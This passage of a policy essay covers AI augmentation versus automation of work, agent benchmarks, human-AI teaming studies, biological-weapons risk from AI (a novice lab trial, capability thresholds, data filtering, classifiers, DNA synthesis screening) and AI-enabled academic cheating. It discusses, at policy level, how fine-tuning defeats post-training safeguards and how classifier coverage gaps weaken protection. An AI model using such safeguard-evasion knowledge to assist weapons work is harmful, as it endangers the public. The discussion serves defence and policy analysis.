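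Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is a limited ambition. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines to do all the work done in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure but no modern medicine. Similarly, a robot cashier would have made a bookshop slightly cheaper to run, whereas Jeff Bezos used computers to sell books in a way no shop could.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested, noting that in an Amazon warehouse it is unclear whether the machines augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. It also questions whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that complements and substitutes are hard to tell apart in practice. The warehouse example does show that a company can augment its customers while giving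 its workers simpler jobs, so a reviewer has to specify whose abilities a design extends.

Acemoglu and colleagues think the market supplies too few tools that extend workers' abilities, even if such tools also make companies more productive. They give three reasons.

Managers may have an incentive to choose technology that makes workers easier to replace, even if it lowers output, because workers whose knowledge is hard to replace can bargain for higher pay. Suppose a firm produces $100 million of value, of which workers get $60 million and shareholders $40 million. If automation reduces the total to $95 million and the workers' share to $45 million, shareholders get $50 million. They gain $10 million even though the total falls by $5 million. These numbers are invented, but Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks that pay workers more than they could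 earn elsewhere.

*Path dependence* favors automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups that depend on their platforms and customers tend to follow them. Tools that need years of development look risky compared with products that are ready to sell.

Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology that treats machines able to outperform people at everything as the field's highest goal. Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this influences research: most benchmarks compare an AI system working alone with a human working alone, so developers earn much more prestige for replacing people than for helping them.

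The evidence that companies underinvest in pro-worker tools is weaker than these explanations. Acemoglu and colleagues call it anecdotal and acknowledge that such tools may be less profitable or harder to build. Kulveit and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that classifies 52% of tasks people do with Claude as augmentation, up from 47% in 2025. This figure measures how people use a general-purpose model, not what companies invest in, but it suggests that plenty of augmentation happens without specially designed tools.

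### Whether spreading expertise helps workers

The economist Joshua Gans thinks two requirements in the definition of pro-worker AI conflict. The technology must expand workers' capabilities and also make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable because it is scarce, and expanding capabilities makes it less scarce. Education had this effect when schools taught everyone to read. Literate people lost their premium, but few people would conclude that schools are bad for workers.

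Suppose 100 technicians earn $80,000 each and another 100 people earn $40,000 each in simpler jobs, for a total of $12 million. A new tool lets the second group do the technicians' work as well.

| Technicians' pay afterwards | Each incumbent | Each newcomer | Total for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | Loses $10,000 | Gains $30,000 | $14 million |
| $60,000 | Loses $20,000 | Gains $20,000 | $12 million |
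| $50,000 | Loses $30,000 | Gains $10,000 | $10 million |

The tool is identical in all three rows. The rows differ in how far pay has to fall before customers want the work of 200 technicians instead of 100, which nobody can learn by inspecting the software. Even in the last row incomes become more equal, which many people would count as a gain. Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that they call such tools ambiguous, not bad, and that new tasks avoid the conflict because demand for expertise grows along with its supply. But this makes "pro-worker" a narrow label, and a government that funded only unambiguous cases would reject many tools that, like schools, help people into better jobs.

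Gans also asks which market failure would justify favouring some technologies over others, the way unpriced pollution justifies action on fossil fuels. The best answer is probably that employers have an incentive to automate in order to weaken workers' bargaining position, even when doing so reduces total output. This specific failure supports action against that kind of automation more clearly than it supports a general preference for tools labelled pro-worker.

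### Whether anyone can predict the effect

Noah Smith doubts that anyone can know which inventions will complement labour. In Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea* (2023), he asks readers to imagine making that judgement in 1870 about the technologies of the next half-century. They could have guessed that cars would ruin people who worked with horses, but not how many jobs cars would create or what those jobs would pay. Wages and living standards were far higher a century later, and even with hindsight it is hard to isolate the effect of any single invention.

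Smith's modern example is a prediction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Smith expects that a panel of experts would predict no better, and so would reward and punish inventors more or less at random. He would rather strengthen unions and the welfare state, which help workers whatever the technology turns out to do.

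Smith's argument is convincing when applied to whole technologies over decades. Economists classify fibre optics as task-creating because they can see what happened, but an official in 1970 might have classified it as a way to make telephone calls cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues have no wage data even for Schneider Electric's tool, which is already in use.

A hospital choosing between two products has an easier problem than a ministry choosing lines of research. The hospital can observe today who makes the decision, what training the work requires and whether staff improve, and it can cancel the contract if the answers change. The questions about design are therefore more useful to purchasers, employers and unions than to the ministry. They are also compatible with Smith's remedies, since a union with a say in how a company uses AI would need to ask them.

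### How reliable agents are in late 2026

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement in most cases, because a collaborator can help without being nearly flawless, as an automated system has to be. A stethoscope, for example, is useful to a doctor without making a diagnosis. They published this in February 2026, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, have improved a great deal since.

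One test, described in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent must complete a whole project to the standard a client would expect from a professional. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for the same model. On either figure, the best agent still failed about five projects in six, but the best success rate had risen about sixfold in nine months. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

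An AI could succeed on such a test and still be unable to do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas a professional often has to work out what the client needs.

Completing long tasks reliably is also much harder than completing them occasionally. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates from models released up to April 2026. If that trend continues, by about December 2026 agents would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person a week. They would not reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks until sometime between September 2028 and August 2030. These dates may be too late, because models released after an earlier forecast could handle tasks typically 3.6 times as long as it had predicted.

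The premise has already weakened considerably in software. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes over 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so each remaining human step causes a delay that the company has a reason to remove.

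Whether unreliability protects a job depends on what an error costs. For a company that considers only money, a human check is worth paying for when:

Error rate × share of errors the person catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose AI gets 5% of customer replies wrong, a clerk would catch 80% of those errors, and each error costs the company $20. Checking then saves $0.80 per reply, so the company will drop a check that costs $1.50. If AI gets only 0.1% of aircraft inspections wrong but each error costs $1 million on average, a mechanic who catches 80% of errors saves $800 per inspection. A $100 check is then worth paying for unless the error rate falls below 1 in 8,000. AI can therefore replace the clerk even though it makes errors fifty times as often as the AI the mechanic supervises.

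AI's unreliability is therefore a poor basis for a policy of augmentation. Employers will keep people anyway where AI makes costly mistakes, but once it becomes reliable, the argument for keeping them has to rest on something else, such as workers' bargaining power or the value of having a person accountable for the decision.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many experiments, have compared human-AI teams with people and AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Most of the experiments it pooled used older and simpler AI.

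In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers containing 1,955 comparisons. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts an average team ahead of about 70% of unaided people if scores follow a bell curve. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

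Both results can be true at once. Suppose AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. If the person overrules the AI in a quarter of cases, chosen no better than at random, the team is right 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85% of the time. That is 15 percentage points better than the person alone, but 5 points worse than the AI alone. Relative ability also mattered in the earlier experiments. Margondai and colleagues report that teams did 0.46 standard deviations better than the stronger partner when that was the human, and 0.54 worse when it was the AI.

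These averages combine very different experiments, only a small share of which tested AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so few of the results can concern the strongest agents of late 2026. As AI improves, it will be the stronger partner on more tasks, and the older pattern suggests that adding a person to those tasks will more often lower performance.

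A better division of labour may change that. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments weren't designed to test whether this was the cause, but the result is still a useful hint for designers. Someone who interviews the client while the AI drafts the contract contributes something the system lacks, whereas someone who approves every output of a system that outperforms them adds cost and perhaps errors, which an employer will eventually notice.

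Before buying an AI system, an employer can compare how well people alone, AI alone and the two together perform the employer's own tasks, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. If AI alone performs best, the employer should divide the task differently or admit that it is keeping the person for reasons other than performance.

### What workers want automated

Performance doesn't show which tasks people would be glad to give up. In the Stanford study *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on computers. After thinking about job loss and how much they enjoyed each task, workers rated how much they would want AI to do the task completely for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

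The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of tasks but 4 or more for only about 7%, which shows moderate interest more than enthusiasm. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3, and several people wanted help with organising their work but not with creating it.

Workers also rated how much collaboration between them and the AI each task would need, from H1 (the AI works alone) to H5 (the AI can't function without continuous human involvement). The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. For nearly half of all tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. Shao and colleagues define an equal partnership as one that outperforms either partner alone, which the meta-analyses suggest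 is difficult to achieve.

Comparing workers' wishes with experts' ratings of what AI could do gives a rough map for developers:

| | AI can do it | AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green light": deploy | Opportunity for research |
| Workers don't want it automated | "Red light": proceed with caution | Low priority |

Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to these tasks, and 41% of the matches fell in the bottom row. This fits the claim that investment neglects what workers want, although an AI model did the matching from short company descriptions.

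The survey ended in May 2025, so experts would now probably move many tasks from the right-hand column to the left. An employer can repeat the survey cheaply with its own staff, but should tell them beforehand what will happen to the hours saved. A clerk may happily give up routine replies to spend more time on disputes, but may answer very differently after learning that the company plans to keep only five of its ten clerks.

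## Applying the choice to biological weapons

Restricting AI has the most support in the case of biological weapons. This misuse meets Anderljung and Hazell's conditions better than almost any other, because an epidemic could kill millions of people, punishment would come too late to help them, and few legitimate users need the most sensitive kinds of assistance. But a restriction can only prevent the harm that AI would otherwise add, so its value depends on how much a model improves an attacker's chances.

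### A laboratory trial with novices

Models now outperform experts on many written tests of laboratory knowledge, but someone who gets good written advice still has to do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with this hands-on work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a standard research tool, not a dangerous pathogen.

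Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters. Participants received no instruction in the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
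|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. The group with AI also got further through the tasks, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

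The trial's results make a very large effect unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Its design made the work easier than an attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. But they could work only in four-hour sessions, could not study at home, and had just four hours of training in using the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. (The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Both had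 a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

The main problem with using the trial for a decision in late 2026 is that its models are old. Most of the trial used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks. These models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, which held participants back when they had to assemble DNA. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

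The trial also covered only novices. Trained scientists may gain much more from the same model because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Any realistic threat model should also include them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. This description leaves open what the scientists intended.

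Even a modest effect can justify a restriction when the possible harm is very large. Suppose that attackers without AI have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If AI made them 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the expected loss would rise by $42 million a year. At 2.62 times, the top of the interval, it would rise by $162 million. Either increase is far more than the $200,000 in lost uses from the earlier hypothetical biology filter. At the bottom of the interval, AI would hinder attackers and the filter would prevent nothing. The probabilities and costs are invented, and nobody knows whether an effect on laboratory tasks would carry over to real attacks.

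### The steps between advice and a weapon

A person who wants to use a biological weapon needs materials, equipment, a place to work and practical skill. The product must then work outside the laboratory, and the person needs a way to use it without being caught or falling ill. An AI model can provide advice on all of this, but someone still has to carry out each step, and failure at any step can end the attempt.

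Having to complete many steps lowers the overall chance of success, but it also means that a small advantage at each step can add up to a large one. If an attacker has a 30% chance of success at each of five steps, the chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If AI multiplied the chance at every step by 1.42, the total would rise to about 1.4%, nearly six times as high. The gains did not seem to compound like this in the trial, where the pooled estimate for the three central tasks together was 1.32. Still, because small gains can compound, a developer shouldn't dismiss a model that helps only a little with each step.

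The same arithmetic supports controls at any single step. If suppliers of materials turn away nine in ten attackers, they reduce the total chance of a successful attack by 90%, however good the advice the attackers receive.

### How developers rate their models

Developers decide how strictly to protect a model partly by rating it against capability thresholds before release. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic placed the model between the two thresholds, with some uncertainty.

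Reaching the lower threshold is no longer unusual. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached it, and in September it did the same for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model, had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

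Verdicts near the higher threshold rest on weaker evidence. For Mythos 5, Anthropic described its conclusion as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for novel weapons in August, so verdicts from before and after aren't strictly comparable. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, criticises the reliance on evaluations that need a lot of human work, and notes that the newest automated test for CB-2 it could find was from May. Tests that need many experts will be hard to repeat properly if new models keep arriving every couple of months.

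Developers have acted before the evidence was clear. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a more systematic approach, which would add warning levels between the two thresholds based on how far a model has removed particular bottlenecks. This would suit the results of the trial, in which AI helped people grow cells but hardly helped them assemble DNA.

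### Four ways to restrict a model

Developers and governments have four main ways to keep attackers from getting dangerous biological help. They differ most in what happens once somebody publishes a model's weights.

| Restriction | Effect on attackers | Cost to research | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model lacks the knowledge, but can use what someone supplies | The model knows less dual-use biology for everyone | Survives publication, until a rival publishes an equally good unfiltered model |
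| Refusals and classifiers | Block requests to the developer's own service | False alarms, mostly for specialists | Ends when the developer loses control of the weights |
| Vetted access | Keeps out people without credentials | Delay, paperwork and exclusion | Ends when the developer loses control of the weights |
| Limits on design models and their data | Raise the skill and money an attacker needs | Slower sharing among biologists | Short for public data, longer for data nobody has published |

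O'Brien and colleagues ran the most informative test of *data filtering*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They trained some models on all of the data and others on what remained after a filter removed documents on dual-use biology. A simple keyword check cleared more than 90% of documents, leaving the rest for a small classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The filtered models had little of the knowledge that the researchers used as a harmless proxy for dangerous biology, and they did no worse at unrelated subjects.

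The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, so the result does not show how the models would withstand a much bigger effort.

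Filtering does not stop a model from using information that a person or a search tool gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood every combination of attacks. This weakness also helps research, because a vaccine scientist can give a filtered model the papers that were left out of its training. An attacker can do the same, but must first find and recognise the right papers, which an unfiltered model could have helped with.

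These models were small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version could answer half the questions on a four-option test. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, and an experiment this small can't show whether it would. Filtering also needs the cooperation of the companies that publish the best open-weight models, which are now mostly Chinese. One reason for hope is that a developer that doesn't sell to biologists would give up very little by adopting the filter.

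*Refusals and classifiers* are easier to adjust than training data, as Anthropic showed when it retrained the filter on Claude Fable 5, but specialists still bear most of the burden. Even after that update, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better classifiers can only partly reduce this burden, because some medicines come from dangerous compounds. For example, scientists developed captopril, a high blood pressure medicine, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

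A filter also has to cover every route to a model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months. The contractors presumably had no interest in weapons, but the gap shows that a developer's overall protection can be much weaker than tests of its classifier suggest. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict on its own risk that it had published in February. An outside auditor should therefore check both how accurate a filter is and which routes to the model it covers.

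*Vetted access* is meant to give researchers back the capabilities that the classifiers block. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic described a programme it was setting up with the US government to let life scientists use its Mythos models, and said it had enrolled the first participants. Until they qualify, biologists and chemists have to use the company's weaker Opus models.

Vetting applicants is probably the best compromise for closed models, but an applicant's intentions are much harder to establish than their employment at a real laboratory. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring vetted accounts. It also has to decide which institutions are legitimate, which puts small laboratories at a disadvantage.

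*Biological design models* need separate treatment because they produce molecules or genetic sequences instead of advice. They work mostly with data about biology, so a filter that looks for dangerous sentences won't help much. Some, like the drug-discovery system MegaSyn, are small, so a law that covers only models trained with enormous amounts of computation would miss them. Anyone who can train a similar model from public data can avoid a developer's controls.

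New data may be a better target for restrictions. A funder could require laboratories to keep a small set of especially sensitive results behind vetted access and leave the rest open. This wouldn't restrict data that is already public, and it would slow some research, since biologists depend on shared data. But nobody can train a model on measurements they don't have, and unlike computing power, unpublished measurements don't get cheaper every year. The restriction could last as long as the laboratories keep the data secure and nobody repeats the experiments.

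### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the adaptation that most directly complements these measures. Suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is.

The idea of screening nucleic acid synthesis is about two decades old. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, companies had screening software they could use voluntarily. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

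The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order above a short minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
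- check customers' identities
- report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to enforce the policy themselves.

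The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from any supplier. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everybody, but NTI points out that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. A future president could also revise the policy, since it isn't a statute. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation, which would protect them from competitors who save money by not screening. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

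Other gaps would remain even with a statute. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the views of several biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers may, but need not, offer to buy back. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

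The international gap may narrow without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Access to American customers is a plausible incentive for large exporters, but it gives a supplier that serves only its home market no reason to change.

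Public measurements of how well suppliers screen would help a great deal here, but most of the available numbers are targets. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those did it well, 72% would stop a dangerous order and 28% would let it through. That would considerably hinder an attacker who had to choose a supplier blindly, but it would hinder one who knew which suppliers were careless much less. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers screen well. This secrecy would also keep the public from checking suppliers, so NIST's confidential tests would have to do that instead.

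AI may also weaken screening. A list of known dangerous sequences is less useful against new ones produced by a design model. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. If the tests found a serious weakness, regulators would have a specific reason to limit access to the design models until screeners could detect the dangerous sequences they produce.

### Surveillance, vaccines and protective equipment

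If an attack succeeds anyway, a society can detect the disease early, prevent infections and vaccinate people. These defences work whichever AI model the attacker used. They also protect against natural epidemics, which is partly why Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, and a government can find them worthwhile without accepting any particular estimate of AI risk.

They are slow, however, which is the main difference from cybersecurity. A vaccine has to go through human trials, then factories have to make enough doses, and health workers have to give one to each person. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days. Regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines about eleven months later, and the US government alone committed more than $10 billion to the effort. The Coalition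 for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, hopes to cut the time to 100 days.

A simple calculation shows how much can happen in that time. Suppose infections double every five days:

Infections after t days = infections at the start × 2^(t ÷ 5)

If infections double every five days, a surveillance system that detects an outbreak 30 days earlier lets the response start six doublings sooner, with one sixty-fourth as many infections. Over 100 days, 20 doublings would turn 100 infections into about 100 million. No real epidemic grows like this for long, because people change their behaviour and become immune. But even a vaccine ready in 100 days would arrive after the worst of a fast outbreak unless something else had slowed it.

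Protective equipment can do that from the first day if it is already in storage. Suppose a country has five million workers who keep its hospitals, food supply and power running, and a reusable respirator costs $40 and lasts ten years in storage. Equipping all of them would cost $200 million, or $20 million a year, excluding storage and fitting. The figures are invented, but they show why a stockpile can be much cheaper than a vaccine programme. Buying after an outbreak begins is much harder because other countries are trying to buy at the same time.

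| Defence | When it helps | What takes the time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Before an attack | Testing software and certifying suppliers; full force in October 2027 | Work for suppliers, institutions and NIST |
| Disease surveillance | In the first weeks | Building laboratories and agreeing how to share data | A permanent budget, including in quiet years |
| Protective equipment | From the first day, if stocked | Manufacture, fitting and training | Purchase, storage and replacement |
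| Vaccines | Months later | Trials, manufacture and delivery | Billions of dollars, much of it in an emergency |

The United States is not well prepared on most of these counts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. The history of DNA screening also suggests that a lack of money is only part of the problem. President Trump ordered a new policy in May 2025, but the government took 18 months to publish one and will take another 11 to bring it into full force. Open-weight models can catch up with several generations of closed ones in that time.

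### Models for defensive research

Developers can also design AI for defence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand the range of solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. The safest tools to develop are those whose output is of little use to an attacker, such as screeners that flag dangerous-looking orders and surveillance models that detect unusual clusters of illness. Companies can distribute these tools widely, though they may need to protect the details of how a screener decides.

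A model that helps design vaccines or treatments is a harder case, because it needs much of the same knowledge as a model that could help an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine targets. Developers can offer these models to vaccine researchers first, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity in Project Glasswing. That is worth doing, but it still relies on restricting everyone else's access.

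Better design tools also speed up only part of the defence. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in days, but everything else took most of a year. AI might shorten trials by picking better candidates or help factories run more smoothly. But defenders would still need volunteers, equipment and an approved product, while an attacker can benefit from a published model immediately.

Augmentation can't replace restriction for biological weapons, though it sometimes can in the workplace. Clerks benefit when their employer buys a tool that supports them, even if other employers buy something worse. But giving a vaccine researcher an excellent defensive model doesn't stop an attacker from using a different one.

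### Restricting materials instead of models

Some people accept that biological weapons are a grave danger but would rather control materials than AI. Their case is strong. Hardly anybody can build a weapon from information alone, and there are far fewer suppliers of synthetic DNA than people with access to a language model. Screening DNA orders works against an attacker who uses an open-weight model, a textbook or a PhD. It also rarely disrupts ordinary research, since most orders resemble nothing dangerous, whereas an AI classifier can block a biologist's requests several times a day. And screening doesn't become obsolete when someone finds a cheaper way to train a model.

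Their opponents can reply that the materials are less of a bottleneck than they seem. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, so screening can't cover every route. Benchtop machines take production out of suppliers' control, much as open weights take models out of developers' control, and old machines will stay in laboratories for years. Materials controls also do little to stop an attacker who already has legitimate access to a laboratory. A model that refuses to help with the difficult parts might still stop that person, or at least leave a record.

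The dispute is largely about which control to rely on most, since almost nobody in it argues for having only one. Given the evidence, controls on materials deserve the larger share of new public money and legislation. They affect every attacker, with or without AI, while nearly all controls on models stop working once the model's weights are published. Open-weight models have almost certainly passed Claude Opus 4 in general ability, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic training make biological weapons. Governments should pay someone now to find out whether open-weight models have also passed it in virology.

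Even so, the restrictions on closed models are worth keeping for now. The strongest closed models may offer the most to trained and well-funded attackers, whom the novice trial did not study, and American screening will not be in full force until October 2027. A sensible policy would keep the classifiers at least until then, give researchers better vetted access, and ask developers of open-weight models to filter their training data. It would then review the classifiers by measuring how much the closed models add to what people can already download and how many dangerous test orders still get past suppliers.

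## Applying the choice to academic cheating

Cheating with AI is far more common than a biological attack, and each case does far less damage. A student's request for an essay looks much like anyone else's. Restricting models therefore achieves little except in a few situations, and schools and universities have to make most of the decisions.

### The grade and the learning

Teachers set essays both to produce a grade that shows other people what a student can do and to improve the student's writing through practice. AI can defeat one purpose without defeating the other. A good writer who hands in a chatbot's essay may lose little skill, but the grade no longer shows how well that student writes. A pupil who copies a chatbot's answers to ungraded homework misleads nobody but may never learn the method.

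Unreliable grades and lost learning also need different remedies. A supervised exam protects the grade and gives students a reason to study, but it can't make them do so. A tutoring program that gives hints instead of answers protects learning but can't show who wrote an essay. Unreliable grades hurt honest students and employers, which is a good reason to enforce a rule. Lost learning mostly hurts the student who skipped the work, so the case for enforcement is weaker, at least for adults. Nursing and similar courses are an exception because patients depend on what the student learned.

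### How many students cheat

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK, 94% of whom had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Most of that use isn't cheating by any ordinary standard, since the most common use, at 61%, was having a concept explained. But 25% had included AI text after editing it, and 12% had put AI text directly into assessed work, up from 3% two years earlier. Some of these students may have been following the rules, and 15% of all students polled considered this acceptable.

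Survey estimates of AI use differ. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that almost a third of students said they did not use AI in their studies. The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (2026) also reports that most students take tests without knowing whether AI is allowed. Respondents may also hide their AI use, so a measurement that doesn't rely on self-reports is useful.

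Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran an AI-text detector on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote five essays and had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% submitted at least one essay that was probably written mostly by AI. The detector flagged virtually no essays from before ChatGPT. In the two previous cycles, applicants who used AI submitted an average of 2.32 AI-written essays. If that average held in 2025, about a quarter of all essays that year were AI-written. Enrolled students may behave differently from applicants because they have more to lose.

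Universities confirm far fewer cases of AI cheating than student surveys suggest. The Guardian asked 155 British universities for their proven cases, and 131 supplied some data. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) reports the result as 5.1 cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. In the 2024 edition of the student survey, 3% of students, or 30 per 1,000, said they had submitted AI text directly. If all of them broke the rules, universities confirmed about one case for every six such students. Some AI cheating probably replaced traditional plagiarism, since The Guardian's *Revealed* also found that confirmed cases of traditional plagiarism had fallen from 19 to 15.2 per 1,000.

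### The exam-time shutdown in China

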